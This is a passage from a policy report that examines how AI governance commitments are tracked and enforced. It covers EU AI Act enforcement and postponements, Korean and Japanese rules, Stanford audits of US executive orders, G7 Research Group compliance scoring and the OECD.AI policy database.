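| 2 August 2026 | Commission enforcement against those developers; transparency duties for chatbots and AI-made images |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk uses such as hiring (originally 2 August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products (originally 2 August 2027) |

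National authorities supervise much of the Act, and at least one government was late in setting up its part. B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) reported on 6 August 2026, a year after the deadline, that Denmark had not yet designated national supervisory authorities and that Danes had no route for complaints. A Dane who discovered that a shop's adviser was an undisclosed chatbot would not have known where to report this breach of EU law. No EU-wide count is easy to find, so it is unclear whether Denmark was an exception.

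The Commission enforces the rules on general-purpose models itself, through the AI Office. Developers have had to follow these rules since August 2025, but Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026) reports that the rules became enforceable only a year later. According to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026), developers must keep documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, and those with the most advanced models must also address risks such as cyber attacks and loss of human control.

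According to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a worldwide turnover of €10 billion could face a fine of up to €300 million.

The Commission took its first enforcement step under its new powers within a month. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) reported in October that the Commission had sent information requests about safety, security and copyright to more than 30 AI companies on 1 September. Companies cannot treat these requests as voluntary, as they could the Hiroshima questionnaire, but the requests are still a long way from a finding that anyone broke the law.

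The office's capacity is in more doubt than its powers. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), about one for each company that received a letter. The Commission has also hired outside help, including the research group METR to help with methods of assessing loss of control. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reported criticism in October of the pace of enforcement and the resources behind it.

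Some of the guidance is missing too. Schwab and colleagues found no official technical standard for general-purpose models. The most detailed safety measures are in a code of practice that binds only the companies that signed it. In 2026, lawmakers removed the Commission's power to extend such a code to other companies.

That change was part of the Digital Omnibus, the same package of amendments that postponed the duties for high-risk AI. It delayed them by 16 months for AI used in areas where a mistake can do serious harm to a person, such as hiring, credit and policing, and by a year for AI that serves as a safety component in products such as machinery.

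### South Korea's law and Japan's guidance

Outside the EU, South Korea has gone furthest towards binding rules on developers. Its Framework Act took effect on 22 January 2026, together with a decree that sets a threshold for the computing power used to train a model. The act requires AI businesses to assess and manage risks, but the government announced a grace period of at least a year before it would impose fines.

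The Korean rules also lack a reporting duty that Schwab and colleagues expected to find. Neither the act nor the decree creates a channel for reporting serious incidents, and the only one in the mapping is in voluntary guidelines for financial companies. If a Korean bank and a Korean hospital used the same model and it failed dangerously in both, the bank should tell its supervisor at once under the guidelines, but the hospital and the developer would have no equivalent instruction. A draft notice for operators of the largest models was out for consultation in July and may close part of this gap.

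The decree also determines which defence and national security uses of AI the act excludes. A future government could therefore narrow the law without asking parliament to amend it, and anyone tracking only the act would miss the change.

In May 2025, Japan's parliament passed an AI promotion act, asking companies to cooperate with government policy but setting no penalties. Schwab and colleagues count no Japanese hard law, probably because the act deals with AI in general and their mapping covers only rules aimed at general-purpose models. The five Japanese texts they include are four sets of guidance and a strategy.

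Some of that guidance has practical force. Under a 2026 guideline on government purchases of generative AI, suppliers complete checklists on testing, and agencies verify a system before release and again after a major update to its model. A Japanese expert told the researchers that companies understand ministry guidance to mean "obey". This is one person's account, but there is reason to believe it in procurement, where a supplier that ignores the checklist can lose the contract. Developers that don't sell to the government risk much less by ignoring guidance.

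An index based on binding law would put South Korea far ahead of Japan, but the mapping cannot show whether Korean developers have changed their conduct more than Japanese ones.

### What Stanford could verify in the United States

The United States has no general AI law, but presidents and Congress have given federal agencies many specific tasks. These tasks are well suited to tracking because the text often names both the agency and the deadline. *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance* (Lawrence, Cui and Ho, 2023), a Stanford study, examines the AI in Government Act of 2020 and two executive orders, which are binding presidential instructions to agencies. The first order, from 2019, concerned American leadership in AI, and the second, from 2020, concerned trustworthy AI inside government.

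They read the three texts line by line and listed every instruction that a federal body "shall" do something, leaving out one whose deadline had not passed. This gave them 45 requirements. In October and November 2022 they searched the public record for evidence on each and assigned one of three codes.

They coded a requirement with a deadline as "implemented" if they found the result, even if it was late, and as "not implemented" if nothing public confirmed it by the deadline. For requirements without a deadline, they accepted strong public signs that the work was under way. They coded a requirement as "not known" if public reporting was absent or unclear.

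| Text | Requirements | Implemented | Not implemented | Not known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI leadership order, 2019 | 23 | 9 | 1 | 13 |
| Trustworthy AI order, 2020 | 16 | 2 | 2 | 12 |
| AI in Government Act, 2020 | 6 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 45 | 12 | 7 | 26 |

The counts come from the study's percentages. Its text gives 11 implemented requirements, but the percentages for the three laws imply 12, which is 27% of 45. The abstract accurately reports that the researchers could verify fewer than 40%, but this makes the result look better than it was.

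Lawrence and colleagues found evidence of failure for only seven requirements and could not verify whether another 26 had been implemented. The true rate of implementation would be 84% if agencies had carried out all 26, and 27% if they had carried out none. Some of the requirements were to "consider" or "pursue" something, which an official can do without leaving a document. The researchers argue that the difficulty of finding out is itself revealing. That is a fair criticism of the government's openness, but weaker evidence about how much work agencies did.

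Two of the requirements allow a firmer conclusion because they obliged agencies to publish something. Agencies with power to regulate AI had to post a plan for doing so, and most agencies had to post an inventory of their own AI systems. The researchers checked the web address specified in the instructions, ran a general web search, searched each agency's own site and looked in the library at AI.gov. An inventory that none of these searches can find has failed at its main purpose, even if it exists.

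Only five of 41 agencies had posted a plan. The Department of Energy's plan had "None" in every section, while the health department's plan identified 11 statutes that the department could use to regulate AI. Both would count equally in a tally of published plans.

The share of agencies without an inventory depended on which agencies the researchers counted. Of 220 agencies that the order might cover, 76% had no inventory. Some of them may have had no AI to list, so the researchers also looked at 49 agencies with known uses of AI, and 47% of those had no inventory. Published inventories also had gaps. The homeland security department left out a facial recognition system that its border agency described on a public website.

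Lawrence and colleagues blame a lack of staff, expertise and leadership, along with vague orders. The orders did not list the agencies they covered, and the researchers got no answer when they asked a member of the responsible committee. The researchers do not rule out other causes, such as officials waiting to see whether a departing president's order would last. After they released their first results in December 2022, eight agencies posted an inventory or explained that they had nothing to report. Some may have been about to do so anyway, but the timing suggests that public tracking can improve compliance.

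### The 2023 order and its replacements

President Joe Biden signed a much larger executive order on AI on 30 October 2023. *Tracking the U.S. AI Executive Order*, from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), divided it into 150 requirements and followed them from November. The researchers marked a requirement as implemented only if they found evidence outside the White House's own fact sheets.

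After 180 days they had confirmed 54 of the 150, with 25 more in progress. Many of the rest were not yet due. In a fact sheet, the White House claimed that agencies had completed all 69 that were due. The tracker listed 49 of these (71%) as confirmed, 11 as in progress and nine as lacking conclusive evidence. The White House may have been right about those nine, since agencies can have good reasons to keep security work private.

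This was a clear improvement on the earlier orders. At 90 days, Stanford HAI had already praised the government's openness, noting that the standards agency NIST had built a web page listing its tasks and deadlines. Funding was a weaker point. Axios' *AI executive order looms over underfunded agencies* (2024) quoted critics who thought NIST had far too little money for the work the order required, including one who called a proposed $10 million "inadequate".

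A later review by Stanford HAI, *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates*, examined whether agencies had appointed chief AI officers and published plans for governing their own use of AI. It found progress but concluded that limited transparency, scarce resources and inconsistent compliance still held agencies back, as quoted in FedScoop's *Stanford report*.

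President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Agencies no longer had to complete the remaining requirements, so a final score for the order would mix tasks they neglected with tasks Trump cancelled.

Some of its content survived in other rules. In a 2024 memo, the White House budget office told agencies to notify people about certain uses of AI and let them opt out, and to provide human review and appeals. The office replaced the memo in April 2025. The new version kept inventories, human oversight and appeals but dropped notice and the opt-out, as Gaikwad and colleagues describe. An appeal is less useful to someone who doesn't know AI played a part in the decision. Congress had written the inventories into a defence law in 2022, which may help explain why they lasted.

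The budget office issued another memo in December 2025 that set new purchasing and transparency requirements for generative AI, according to the Atlantic Council's *Artificial Intelligence Technology & Innovation*. A tracker that stopped when Trump revoked the order would miss both sets of rules, and recording only the current rules would leave out what people lost.

The Trump administration set out its own list of tasks in the AI Action Plan of July 2025. The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) checked the plan's 103 recommendations on 27 August 2026. The administration had completed an administrative output for seven (7%), partly implemented 54, and had work in progress on nine, so 68% showed some progress. The audit could not publicly verify the other 33.

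The audit describes this as significant progress, which is reasonable for a plan that was only 13 months old. But it found the strongest record on recommendations that a department could satisfy by issuing a document, and far less evidence of new power supply, trained workers or signed export deals. Chief AI officers and inventories were similarly easy for the earlier trackers to check, because an outsider can confirm in minutes that they exist, whether or not anyone uses them.

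### When a postponed rule is a broken promise

A government that postpones a rule may be failing to keep a promise or correcting a rule that nobody could yet apply, and the EU's postponement of its high-risk duties fits both descriptions.

The Commission proposed the delay in November 2025 because technical standards were late and several countries had not set up their supervision. Without standards, a company that sells hiring software would have had to prove in August 2026 that its product met broad legal requirements, with no agreed test. In a country without a supervisor, it would have had nobody to ask. Enforcing the original date could have punished careful firms for misjudging what the law required, but leaving the date in place without enforcing it would have taught companies that EU deadlines do not matter. Lawmakers set new fixed dates, so outsiders can still check whether the EU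 keeps its promise.

The delay is arguably a failure because the missing authorities and standards were themselves promised. Member states had to name their authorities by August 2025, and the Commission had asked European standards bodies for the standards in 2023. People rejected by an unfair hiring system must now wait another 16 months for the protection the EU promised them. Schwab and colleagues cite the analyst Anton Leicht, who sees the repeated delays as evidence that the Act has faltered and that enforcement against frontier developers is politically fragile. His point about enforcement has looked weaker since September, because the Commission kept its date for enforcement against those developers and wrote to them within a month.

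On balance, the decision to postpone was a sensible correction, but governments and the Commission had created much of the need for it. A tracker can record this without choosing between the two readings if it marks late designations as missed deadlines and the high-risk duties as postponed, and keeps the old dates beside the new ones. If the standards and supervisors are ready by December 2027 and the duties then apply, the delay will have worked. A second postponement for the same reasons would be much harder to defend.

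A delayed law can also be replaced before it takes effect, as happened in Colorado. The state passed an AI Act in 2024 to protect people from unfair automated decisions, and later moved its starting date from February to June 2026. Gaikwad and colleagues note that it replaced the law in May 2026. The original duties never applied to any company, so nobody can find out whether they would have worked.

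## How the G7 Research Group scores leaders' AI promises

Most of the trackers described so far follow a single law, order or pledge. The G7 Research Group, a network of students, academics and professionals, instead samples the promises that G7 leaders make at their annual summit and scores how well each member keeps them. It has done this every year since 1996, and its samples have included AI promises since 2018, when the leaders first made them.

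Politicians quote the results. *2024 G7 Apulia Summit Final Compliance Report* (Rudolph and MacKellar, 2025) reprints a 2015 speech in which the German chancellor, Angela Merkel, cited the group's figure of about 80% compliance for the G7 and added that Germany, at 87%, "comes off pretty well".

### From communiqué to percentage

The group follows the Global Governance Program's *Compliance Coding Manual for International Institutional Commitments* (2026), which also covers the G20 and the BRICS group of emerging economies. Analysts first extract every commitment from the summit texts. A statement counts as a commitment if it is precise, concerns future action and politically binds the members themselves. The verbs "pledge", "agree" and "will" normally mark a commitment, while "welcome", "note" and "look forward to" do not.

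Under these rules, the New Delhi Declaration of 2026 would contain few commitments. The scientific report that ministers in Seoul looked forward to would not count as one, although it is the clearest kept promise from the AI summits.

Analysts also split long sentences into separate commitments. At the 2024 summit in Apulia, Italy, leaders said they would work to ensure that AI creates good jobs, empowers workers, fosters inclusion and improves labour market policies. The group counted this as four commitments, one for each goal.

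A summit can produce hundreds of commitments, so the group selects about 20 to score. It first looks for important commitments that together reflect the range of subjects covered at the summit. It may then consider whether members can act within a year, whether reliable information is available and whether a scoring rule would be easy to write. These practical tests make sense for volunteers, but they favour promises that are easy to document.

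Each selected promise gets its own scoring rule. The manual recommends that one person draft all the rules for a summit, to keep them consistent. Analysts then search public sources for what each member did between that summit and the next, starting with government press releases, then international organisations and major news outlets. They give a member +1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance or work in progress, and −1 for failure or for acting against the promise. The group publishes interim results covering the period up to the end of the year, and final results shortly before the next summit.

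To get a percentage, the group averages the members' scores and converts the mean:

percentage = 100 × (mean + 1) / 2

If every member complies only partly, the mean is 0 and the published score is 50%. A score of 80% can mean that 60% of members complied fully and the rest partly, or that 80% complied fully and the rest failed, so the score is not the percentage of promises kept.

The scores measure compliance but do not show that the summit caused it. The manual does not require analysts to prove strict causality, so a government that fulfils a promise by chance can still receive credit. Attributing compliance to the summit requires other evidence.

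### The 2024 promise on AI at work

One of the 20 promises the group scored from the Apulia summit was to make AI a force for inclusion and equal opportunity at work. The assessment ran from 15 June 2024 to 15 May 2025, and the group scored this broad aim by counting actions.

| Score | What a member had to do |
|---|---|
| +1 | Take at least four strong actions, such as funding research on AI and jobs, setting up retraining or leading a summit on AI and work |
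| 0 | Take one to three strong actions, or at least four weak ones, such as attending meetings or voicing support |
| −1 | Take no strong action and fewer than four weak ones, act against the promise, or promote AI at work with no step towards inclusion |

Seven members scored +1 and France scored 0. The mean score is 0.875, which the formula converts to 93.75%. The group published this as 94%.

France's lower score is hard to justify from the published evidence. During the period, France hosted the Paris AI summit, whose themes included the future of work, and the rule lists leading a summit on AI and work as a strong action. Its entry also includes an AI training module for finance ministry staff, €400,000 for an industrial AI workshop expected to create about 30 jobs, and an agreement between a research institute and a university that the analyst linked to AI skills. A generous reader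 could count four strong actions. The analyst found only "a few" and noted that France had not committed significant money or carried out legal reform, though the rule required neither.

Germany's entry makes the problem clearer. Germany received +1 for 11 dated items, against France's 13. Some of its actions were substantial, including €8.3 million of federal and state money for a centre to help medium-sized companies use AI, and a conference with the OECD on AI and the labour market. But the entry also credits Germany with issuing the Paris summit statement, which France, as host, issued too. It also lists the start of the EU's AI Act, which applies in France as well but does not appear in the French entry.

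Neither entry shows which actions were counted as strong or weak, so readers cannot reproduce the count. Different analysts wrote the two entries, and one may have been stricter. The overall score would have been 100% if France had received +1, and 88% if both France and Germany had received 0.

The count is also not adjusted for the size of an action or of a member's economy. Four small training schemes satisfy the rule, but a single national programme does not, even if it reaches more people than all four combined. Every member needed four actions, although the American economy is more than ten times the size of Canada's.

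### Why the United States scored +1

The United States received full marks even though President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order on AI in January 2025, seven months into the assessment period. A member scores −1 if it acts against the promise, and this may include cancelling strong actions or their associated policies and programmes.

The analyst said the revocation inhibited the government's ability to enforce rules on AI. The entry also covers the April 2025 memo that replaced an earlier one on how agencies use AI. The analyst thought the recent deregulation raised concerns because it lacked an explicit focus on inclusion, but that it did not reverse inclusive policies or directly undermine equal opportunity at work. The analyst therefore judged that other American efforts on education, apprenticeships and inclusion outweighed the deregulation.

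The American entry supports the first part of that reasoning. At least four of its 32 dated items fit the promise well, though many others have little to do with inclusion at work, such as a memorandum on national security and a semiconductor plant in Indiana. The Biden administration committed $504 million to regional technology hubs, including some in marginalised areas, and announced more than $100 million for purposes that included education and careers for marginalised groups. The National Science Foundation put $8 million into training a diverse workforce in AI. A further $210 million for technology hubs followed in January 2025, so the United States had passed the threshold of four before the government changed.

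The part about reversals is weaker. The rule's list of strong actions includes programmes that regulate AI to protect workers, so if the 2023 order did that, revoking it was a cancellation of the kind the rule describes. The analyst could have settled this by listing what the order required on employment and which of those measures remained in force. The entry doesn't do this, and its conclusion mentions the replaced memo but not the order.

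The rule also does not specify which score applies when a member meets the tests for both +1 and −1 in the same year. A score of 0, for partial compliance, is not available as a compromise because the rule reserves it for members with fewer strong actions. The analyst had to weigh the whole record, as the manual allows, and another analyst could have weighed it differently. A score of −1 for the United States would have lowered the G7 result from 94% to 81%.

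The larger problem is that one score covers two administrations with different policies. Of the 32 items, 28 date from before the change of administration. Only one of the other four, an April 2025 order on AI education and apprenticeships, is clearly connected to inclusion. The +1 fairly summarizes what the United States did over the eleven months but poorly reflects its policy at the end of them. The group could have avoided this by publishing a separate score for each administration.

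### Four assessments behind a 92% average

*G7 AI Governance* (Kirton, 2025), a paper by a leading member of the group, reports that G7 members' average compliance with their AI promises is 92%, compared with 78% for all subjects since the summits began. Kirton concludes that governments do at home what their leaders promise together. But the 92% comes from assessments of four of the 127 commitments listed in the paper's table.

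| Summit | Commitments listed | Promise assessed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charlevoix, 2018 | 24 | Promote workforce development and retraining | 75% |
| Biarritz, 2019 | 1 | Keep exploring ways to share AI research and good practice | 100% |
| Cornwall, 2021 | 1 | Aim to rally partners around a human-centred approach to AI | 94% |
| Hiroshima, 2023 | 6 | Have ministers set up the Hiroshima AI Process | 100% |
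| Apulia, 2024 | 25 | Foster inclusion and equal opportunity at work | 94%, left out of the average |
| Kananaskis, 2025 | 70 | None yet in December 2025 | — |

The total of 127 is too large a base for calculating the share of AI commitments scored, because it includes 22 Kananaskis commitments on quantum technology. Without them, there are 105 AI commitments, and the group had scored just under 4% of these. Kirton left out the Apulia score, which was already public when he wrote. This looks like an oversight, since including it would have raised the average slightly, to 93%.

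The four AI promises the group scored differ in kind from the rest, which limits what such a small sample can show. Leaders made only one AI promise in 2019 and one in 2021, and the group scored both. These were soft promises that diplomats could satisfy largely through meetings and joint statements. The 2023 promise was to start a process. Only the 2018 promise, on retraining, called for domestic programmes, and it received the lowest score of the four.

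The average also gives the four scores equal weight, although one comes from a summit that made 24 AI commitments and two come from summits that made only one. Weighting each score by the number of AI commitments made at its summit lowers the average from 92% to 81%. The lower figure is no more reliable, because it assumes that one retraining promise can represent 23 other commitments, but the 11-point difference shows how little can be concluded from four scores.

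No assessment in the table tested a specific safeguard. By Kirton's count, 21 of the 24 Charlevoix promises dealt with risks, including promises to safeguard privacy, invest in cybersecurity and give guidance on human intervention in decisions made by AI. The assessments don't show whether members kept these promises.

Some promises without a score would have been easy to check. At Apulia, leaders said they would develop a brand for organisations that report under the Hiroshima code, and launch an action plan on AI at work. The OECD now runs the brand, and leaders cited the completed action plan a year later, so the G7 kept both promises. Leaving them out probably lowered the group's figures, if anything. (Both also appear twice in Kirton's list, because leaders repeated them in different parts of the communiqué.)

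Scott (2026), the group's legal adviser, puts compliance with promises on digital technology, AI and quantum together at 74%, based on 22 assessments going back to 2000. That is slightly below the average for all subjects, whereas Kirton's figure for AI alone is well above it. Scott's numbers are also not entirely consistent, because the average should be a little higher than 74% if 72% was the lowest score for any summit, as Scott writes. But 22 assessments are a better basis than four for judging G7 promises on technology, even if most of them have little to do with AI in particular.

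### The 2025 results

In June 2026 the group published final scores for the previous year's summit in Kananaskis, Canada. The *2025 G7 Kananaskis Summit Final Compliance Report* (van Nieuwstadt and Goheen, 2026) put overall compliance at 80% across 20 promises, up from 75% in the interim results. The EU scored highest at 95%, followed by Canada, the host, at 93%. The United States and France tied at 73%, and Japan scored lowest at 65%.

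The overall score was well below the 92% for Apulia and the 96% for Hiroshima. The group scores a different set of promises each year, so the drop does not mean that governments became less reliable by that amount. The 2025 set included a roadmap for critical minerals markets that scored only 31%, and two promises on wildfires that scored 69% each.

Three of the 20 promises came from the leaders' statement on AI.

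| Promise | Members that complied only partly | Interim score | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work with developing countries to close digital divides | Germany | 94% | 94% |
| Sustain investment in programmes that help small firms adopt AI | Japan, United States | 75% | 88% |
| Adopt AI in energy systems and supply chains | Japan, United Kingdom | 81% | 88% |

No member scored −1 on any of the three commitments, which average 90%. The first is only loosely about AI, since a government could make progress by extending broadband. The second commits governments to keep spending on something most already wanted to support.

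The 90% is based on only three of the 47 promises in the AI statement, and none of the three was among the eight that Kirton had marked as recognising risks from AI. It is therefore a reasonable sign that G7 governments continue to promote AI after promising to do so, but almost no evidence about whether they keep promises to restrain it.

The group also did not select for scoring a promise that had a firm deadline. Leaders told their ministers to deliver a work plan on AI and energy before the end of 2025, and Kirton reports that the ministers produced one in Toronto at the end of October. Checking whether the plan was delivered would have required no judgement about strong and weak actions, but it would have revealed little about effort, because writing a plan is much easier than changing an energy system.

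The number of promises counted for the whole summit varies by source: 148 in the final report, 149 in Kirton's table, and 150 in Goheen and van Nieuwstadt (2026), in a book for the next summit. These differences are too small to affect any conclusion, but they show that even the first step, extracting the commitments, involves judgement.

### A perfect score in the G20

The group's sister project scores the G20, which includes China, Russia, India and Brazil. At their New Delhi summit in September 2023, G20 leaders promised to promote international cooperation on AI and further discussion of how to govern it. In *2023 G20 New Delhi Summit Final Compliance Report*, Raina and Batra (2024) gave all 20 members +1, for a score of 100%.

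The scoring rule made failure very unlikely. A member had to act to promote cooperation and to further discussion of governance, but a single action could do both. Verbal support counted, and the action did not have to be new. In March 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted by consensus a resolution calling for cooperation on AI and for compatible technical standards. Every country in the G20 is a UN member, so that resolution alone arguably gave each of them most of what it needed.

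Argentina's entry lists the resolution, a seminar on web accessibility, a regional conference on AI and digital sovereignty, and membership of the Hiroshima Process Friends Group. These activities match the promise, because leaders had promised only to cooperate and talk.

The Apulia analysts would have treated much of this as weak. They put attending meetings and voicing support in the lower category, and a member that did nothing else could not score above 0. The G20's 100% therefore does not mean that its members took AI more seriously than the G7 members who scored 94% the following year. The manual suggests comparing results across the G7, G20 and BRICS, but such comparisons would be meaningful only for promises of similar difficulty, scored under similar rules.

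### Objections and the group's replies

Many of the published criticisms of the method come from the group itself. In its manual, the group acknowledges that the promises it selects are not random and may not include the most important one on a subject. The group argues that a systematic selection gives a fair picture of the summit as a whole. That is plausible for an overall score based on 20 promises, but it does little to support an average score for AI, because the group has scored only one AI promise from most summits.

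Critics have also long objected that the scoring counts easy and hard promises equally. In *Compliance with G8 Commitments*, Juricevic (2000) proposed scoring each promise's ambition out of five, partly by whether it would change the status quo. Kirton added a quicker test to the manual in March 2026. It classes a promise as ambitious if it uses a verb such as "adopt", "implement" or "promote", but not if it uses one such as "continue", "sustain" or "reaffirm". On this test, the 2025 promise to adopt AI in energy systems is ambitious, but the promise to sustain investment in AI for small firms is not.

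Kirton's first results make a misleading comparison between ambitious and unambitious promises, because the method halves the scores of unambitious ones. Members complied with ambitious promises from Kananaskis at an interim rate of 78% and with unambitious ones at 35%, which Kirton calls perhaps paradoxical. Before the halving, the rate for unambitious promises was about 70%, so the halving accounts for most of the gap. The remaining eight points are a small difference for a sample of 20. The test also depends on wording alone, and a government can "promote" something with almost no effort.

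The group's instructions conflict on how to treat a member when analysts find no evidence. Under one chapter of the manual, the member receives −1 if a full search finds nothing, but under the report template, members without available data are excluded. If seven members scored +1 and analysts found nothing on the eighth, the first instruction would produce 88% and the second 100%. The group concedes that incomplete information probably lowers some scores. Its preference for government press releases tends to raise them, because ministries announce new programmes more readily than cuts.

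The group accepts that its three-point scale leaves a lot to individual judgement. The group's main safeguard is to publish its evidence. The Apulia chapter on AI at work has more than 230 footnotes, and anyone can follow them and dispute a score, as with the French and American entries. This is a strength, and few other trackers of AI promises offer as much detail on each government.

Some mistakes remain even though the evidence is published. The Apulia chapter credits the EU with a statement that the Council of Europe's AI convention would come into force in September 2024. The convention is not an EU text, and it only opened for signature that month. The chapter also reports that more than 100 countries issued the Paris summit statement, but press counts were about sixty. Neither error would change a score, because both members were credited with many other actions.

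The group relies on volunteers and receives no direct funding for the reports. It says the work is insulated from its sponsored conferences and books. Students do much of the work, and one of the two people who led the 2025 assessment was a fourth-year student. This does not necessarily make the scores worse, but it makes a second opinion more valuable. Under the manual, team leaders and editors review the reports, but two analysts are not required to score the same member separately and compare results. Without this double scoring, nobody can measure coder agreement, which is how often two people reach the same score from the same evidence. Wang and colleagues used double scoring for every company in their study of the White House pledges.

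The group invites comments on its reports, keeps them anonymous and says it can change scores if new material appears. Interim reports give governments and outside experts several months to point out missing actions before the final version. Governments have more reason to respond than their critics do, because an official can quickly send a list of overlooked programmes, while a critic would have to show that a programme was cancelled or never started. Between the interim and final reports on the 2025 summit, six of the eight members improved their average scores, Canada's stayed the same and the United States' fell. Much of the improvement may reflect five more months of government activity, since each report counts everything done since the summit.

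## The OECD.AI database of national policies

The OECD relies on governments for information much more heavily than the G7 Research Group, which lets them send a list of programmes its analysts overlooked. The OECD asks governments to supply a large part of the record for the database of national AI policies on its online observatory, OECD.AI. The database held 2,297 initiatives from more than 80 jurisdictions in mid-2026, according to the OECD's *Pilot for the AI Policy Toolkit*. It lists the initiatives, but nobody scores them.

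### What the database has to do with the AI Principles

The OECD's 2019 recommendation has five principles describing trustworthy AI, such as transparency and accountability, and five recommendations to governments. These recommendations ask governments to invest in research, build up the data and computing that AI needs, set suitable rules, train people and cooperate internationally. The ITU counted 47 governments that adhered to the text in 2025.

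The OECD opened the observatory in February 2020 to help governments act on the recommendation. The database draws on a survey in which governments list the initiatives they have "to implement" the five recommendations. As a result, many answers are recorded as implementation from the start.

Some of the initiatives are much older than the 2019 recommendation. *Building Trust in AI* (2023), by Susan Ariel Aaronson of the Canadian think tank CIGI, notes that Belgium had listed a microelectronics centre founded in 1984 and Italy a supercomputing centre with a start date of 1969. Both may serve the recommendation's aims, but it can't have caused them.

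### How an entry is made

Each government can appoint one or more national contact points, who submit and update its policies. Under the OECD's 2023 guidance for contact points, they assign each initiative at least one of 25 policy instruments, such as a national strategy or an AI-related regulation. The survey also covers which of the AI Principles the initiative addresses, its budget, whether it receives private funding and whether anyone has evaluated it. Records can also include the responsible organisation and the start and end dates.

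The rules for inclusion are generous. A government can list a national strategy it is only planning to launch. A data protection law qualifies if it mentions AI or a related subject such as automated decisions. A contact point who can't answer a mandatory question may leave it blank and tell the OECD.

In 2025 the OECD replaced the original database with the Policy Navigator, which has better search filters and a wider range of sources. New submissions now appear immediately, and OECD analysts and the contact points review them. The contact points also validate their countries' data twice a year. If a ministry cancels a programme just after one of these checks, the entry could remain wrong for six months unless someone notices sooner.

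Each entry shows who added it, who last changed it and when (OECD, 2025). This helps with tracking because readers can tell a government's own account from one written by OECD staff. The OECD does not vet submissions for effectiveness, so neither kind of entry confirms that a policy worked.

The database has grown quickly. Aaronson counted 814 initiatives in August 2022, and the OECD's *National AI policies & strategies* (2021), the front page of the old database, gave a total of more than 1,000 in March 2025. The Navigator had more than 1,300 when the OECD announced it, and the total rose by about a thousand over roughly the next year.

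Much of that last increase, from 1,300 to 2,297, probably reflects better collection, so it doesn't show that AI policy grew by 77%. The OECD planned to import initiatives from a separate study of EU countries, and it searched for missing policies before releasing its AI Policy Toolkit. It has also asked government teams, through a published form (OECD, 2026), to submit examples of AI they use in their own work, and the current listing contains many such software tools.

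### The entry for Britain's safety institute

The OECD's *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026) is an entry for a body whose record is easy to check elsewhere. According to its labels, an OECD analyst added the entry on 17 July 2026 and an analyst updated it on 28 July, so the British government apparently did not write it. The entry has a summary, a longer overview and a few standard fields, which classify the institute under "Advisory bodies, offices or processes", give 2023 as its start year and mark it "Active".

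The overview correctly describes an institute that tests advanced models before and after release. Other details do not match what the British government has published. The entry dates the name change to January 2025, a month too early. Anyone using it to study whether the Paris summit influenced the name change would wrongly place the change before the summit.

The entry also describes the new mandate as broader, citing cyber threats that the institute was testing for before the change. It refers to the international network by its original name, which members had dropped seven months earlier.

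The largest difference is that the entry omits the institute's planned budget, the size of its technical staff and the number of models tested, all of which the science department publishes. The entry also has no information on evaluation. The label "Active" is accurate, but it would be equally accurate if the institute had lost half its staff.

An analyst writing the entry is not tempted to flatter the government, as an official might be, but can still make mistakes. An official who works with the institute would probably have known when its name changed. The British contact point can correct the error during the twice-yearly validation.

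Even the OECD's entry about its own database is unfinished. *Global AI Initiatives Navigator (GAIIN)* (2025) uses another name for the Policy Navigator. A contact point added the entry in July 2025, and its overview still read "To be determined" after an analyst updated it on 25 December.

### Aaronson's search for evaluations

An evaluation examines whether a programme achieved its objectives, so it would be much better evidence than an "active" label. Aaronson used the database to find out how often governments had evaluated their initiatives. With a research assistant, she reviewed all 814 initiatives that 61 countries and the EU had listed by 25 August 2022. Thirty were blank and four were duplicates, which left 780.

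Aaronson sorted the initiatives into new types because the OECD's categories overlapped and were not always clearly defined. Strategies were the largest group, with 174, followed by 134 funded programmes and 82 new government bodies. Aaronson also followed the evaluation links and compared entries with governments' own websites. Governments had labelled 48 initiatives as evaluated, and the table shows the findings for each.

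| What Aaronson found | Initiatives |
|---|---|
| No link to an evaluation | 27 |
| A report that did not evaluate the initiative | 8 |
| A completed evaluation with a clear method | 4 |
| A document without a method, which she counted as an evaluation in progress | 3 |
| An error page | 3 |
| A government website without the evaluation | 2 |
| A Japanese document that she could not translate | 1 |

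She could obtain an evaluation for four of 814 entries, or 0.49%. Her headline result, that governments had evaluated only these four programmes, is too firm a reading of the evidence. Her search depended on what governments had told the OECD, and a ministry could have evaluated a programme without updating its entry. The 814 entries also include the blanks and duplicates, and items that nobody would normally evaluate, such as 31 government reports.

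The result for the 48 labelled initiatives is more informative because governments had made a specific claim about each one. Aaronson could confirm only four of these claims, or 8%. Some of the 27 initiatives without a link may have had real evaluations, but a reader in 2022 had little reason to trust the label.

The four evaluations also contain very little about AI policy. One from 2011 examined Norway's data protection authority, one from 2015 assessed Canadian funding for genomics, and one from 2019 reviewed Denmark's innovation fund. Aaronson had to request a copy of the Norwegian evaluation by email.

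Only the fourth, from 2020, dealt with an AI strategy, which was Canada's. The consulting firm Accenture carried out the evaluation with CIFAR, the research institute that ran the strategy. They concluded that Canada had a "coordinated and flourishing ecosystem". Aaronson doubts the evaluation's independence in one table but lists independence as a strength in her appendix, because both organisations were outside government. Her doubt is better founded, since CIFAR was helping to judge its own work.

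### Entries that did not match government records

Aaronson found that some information in the database was wrong or out of date. Australia had two entries for AI doctoral scholarships, neither of which appeared on the website where its government listed AI programmes. Poland had two entries with the same title, one with an end date of 2030 and one with none. Portugal listed a programme for simplifying paperwork that did not seem to involve AI. She also found no evidence of some public consultations that governments had reported.

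Not all of these discrepancies mean that a government made a false claim. The Australian scholarship entries gave end dates of 2021 and 2022, so officials may have removed finished programmes from their own site. Poland may have listed two versions of one policy. But in both cases, someone counting entries would overstate what the government was doing in August 2022.

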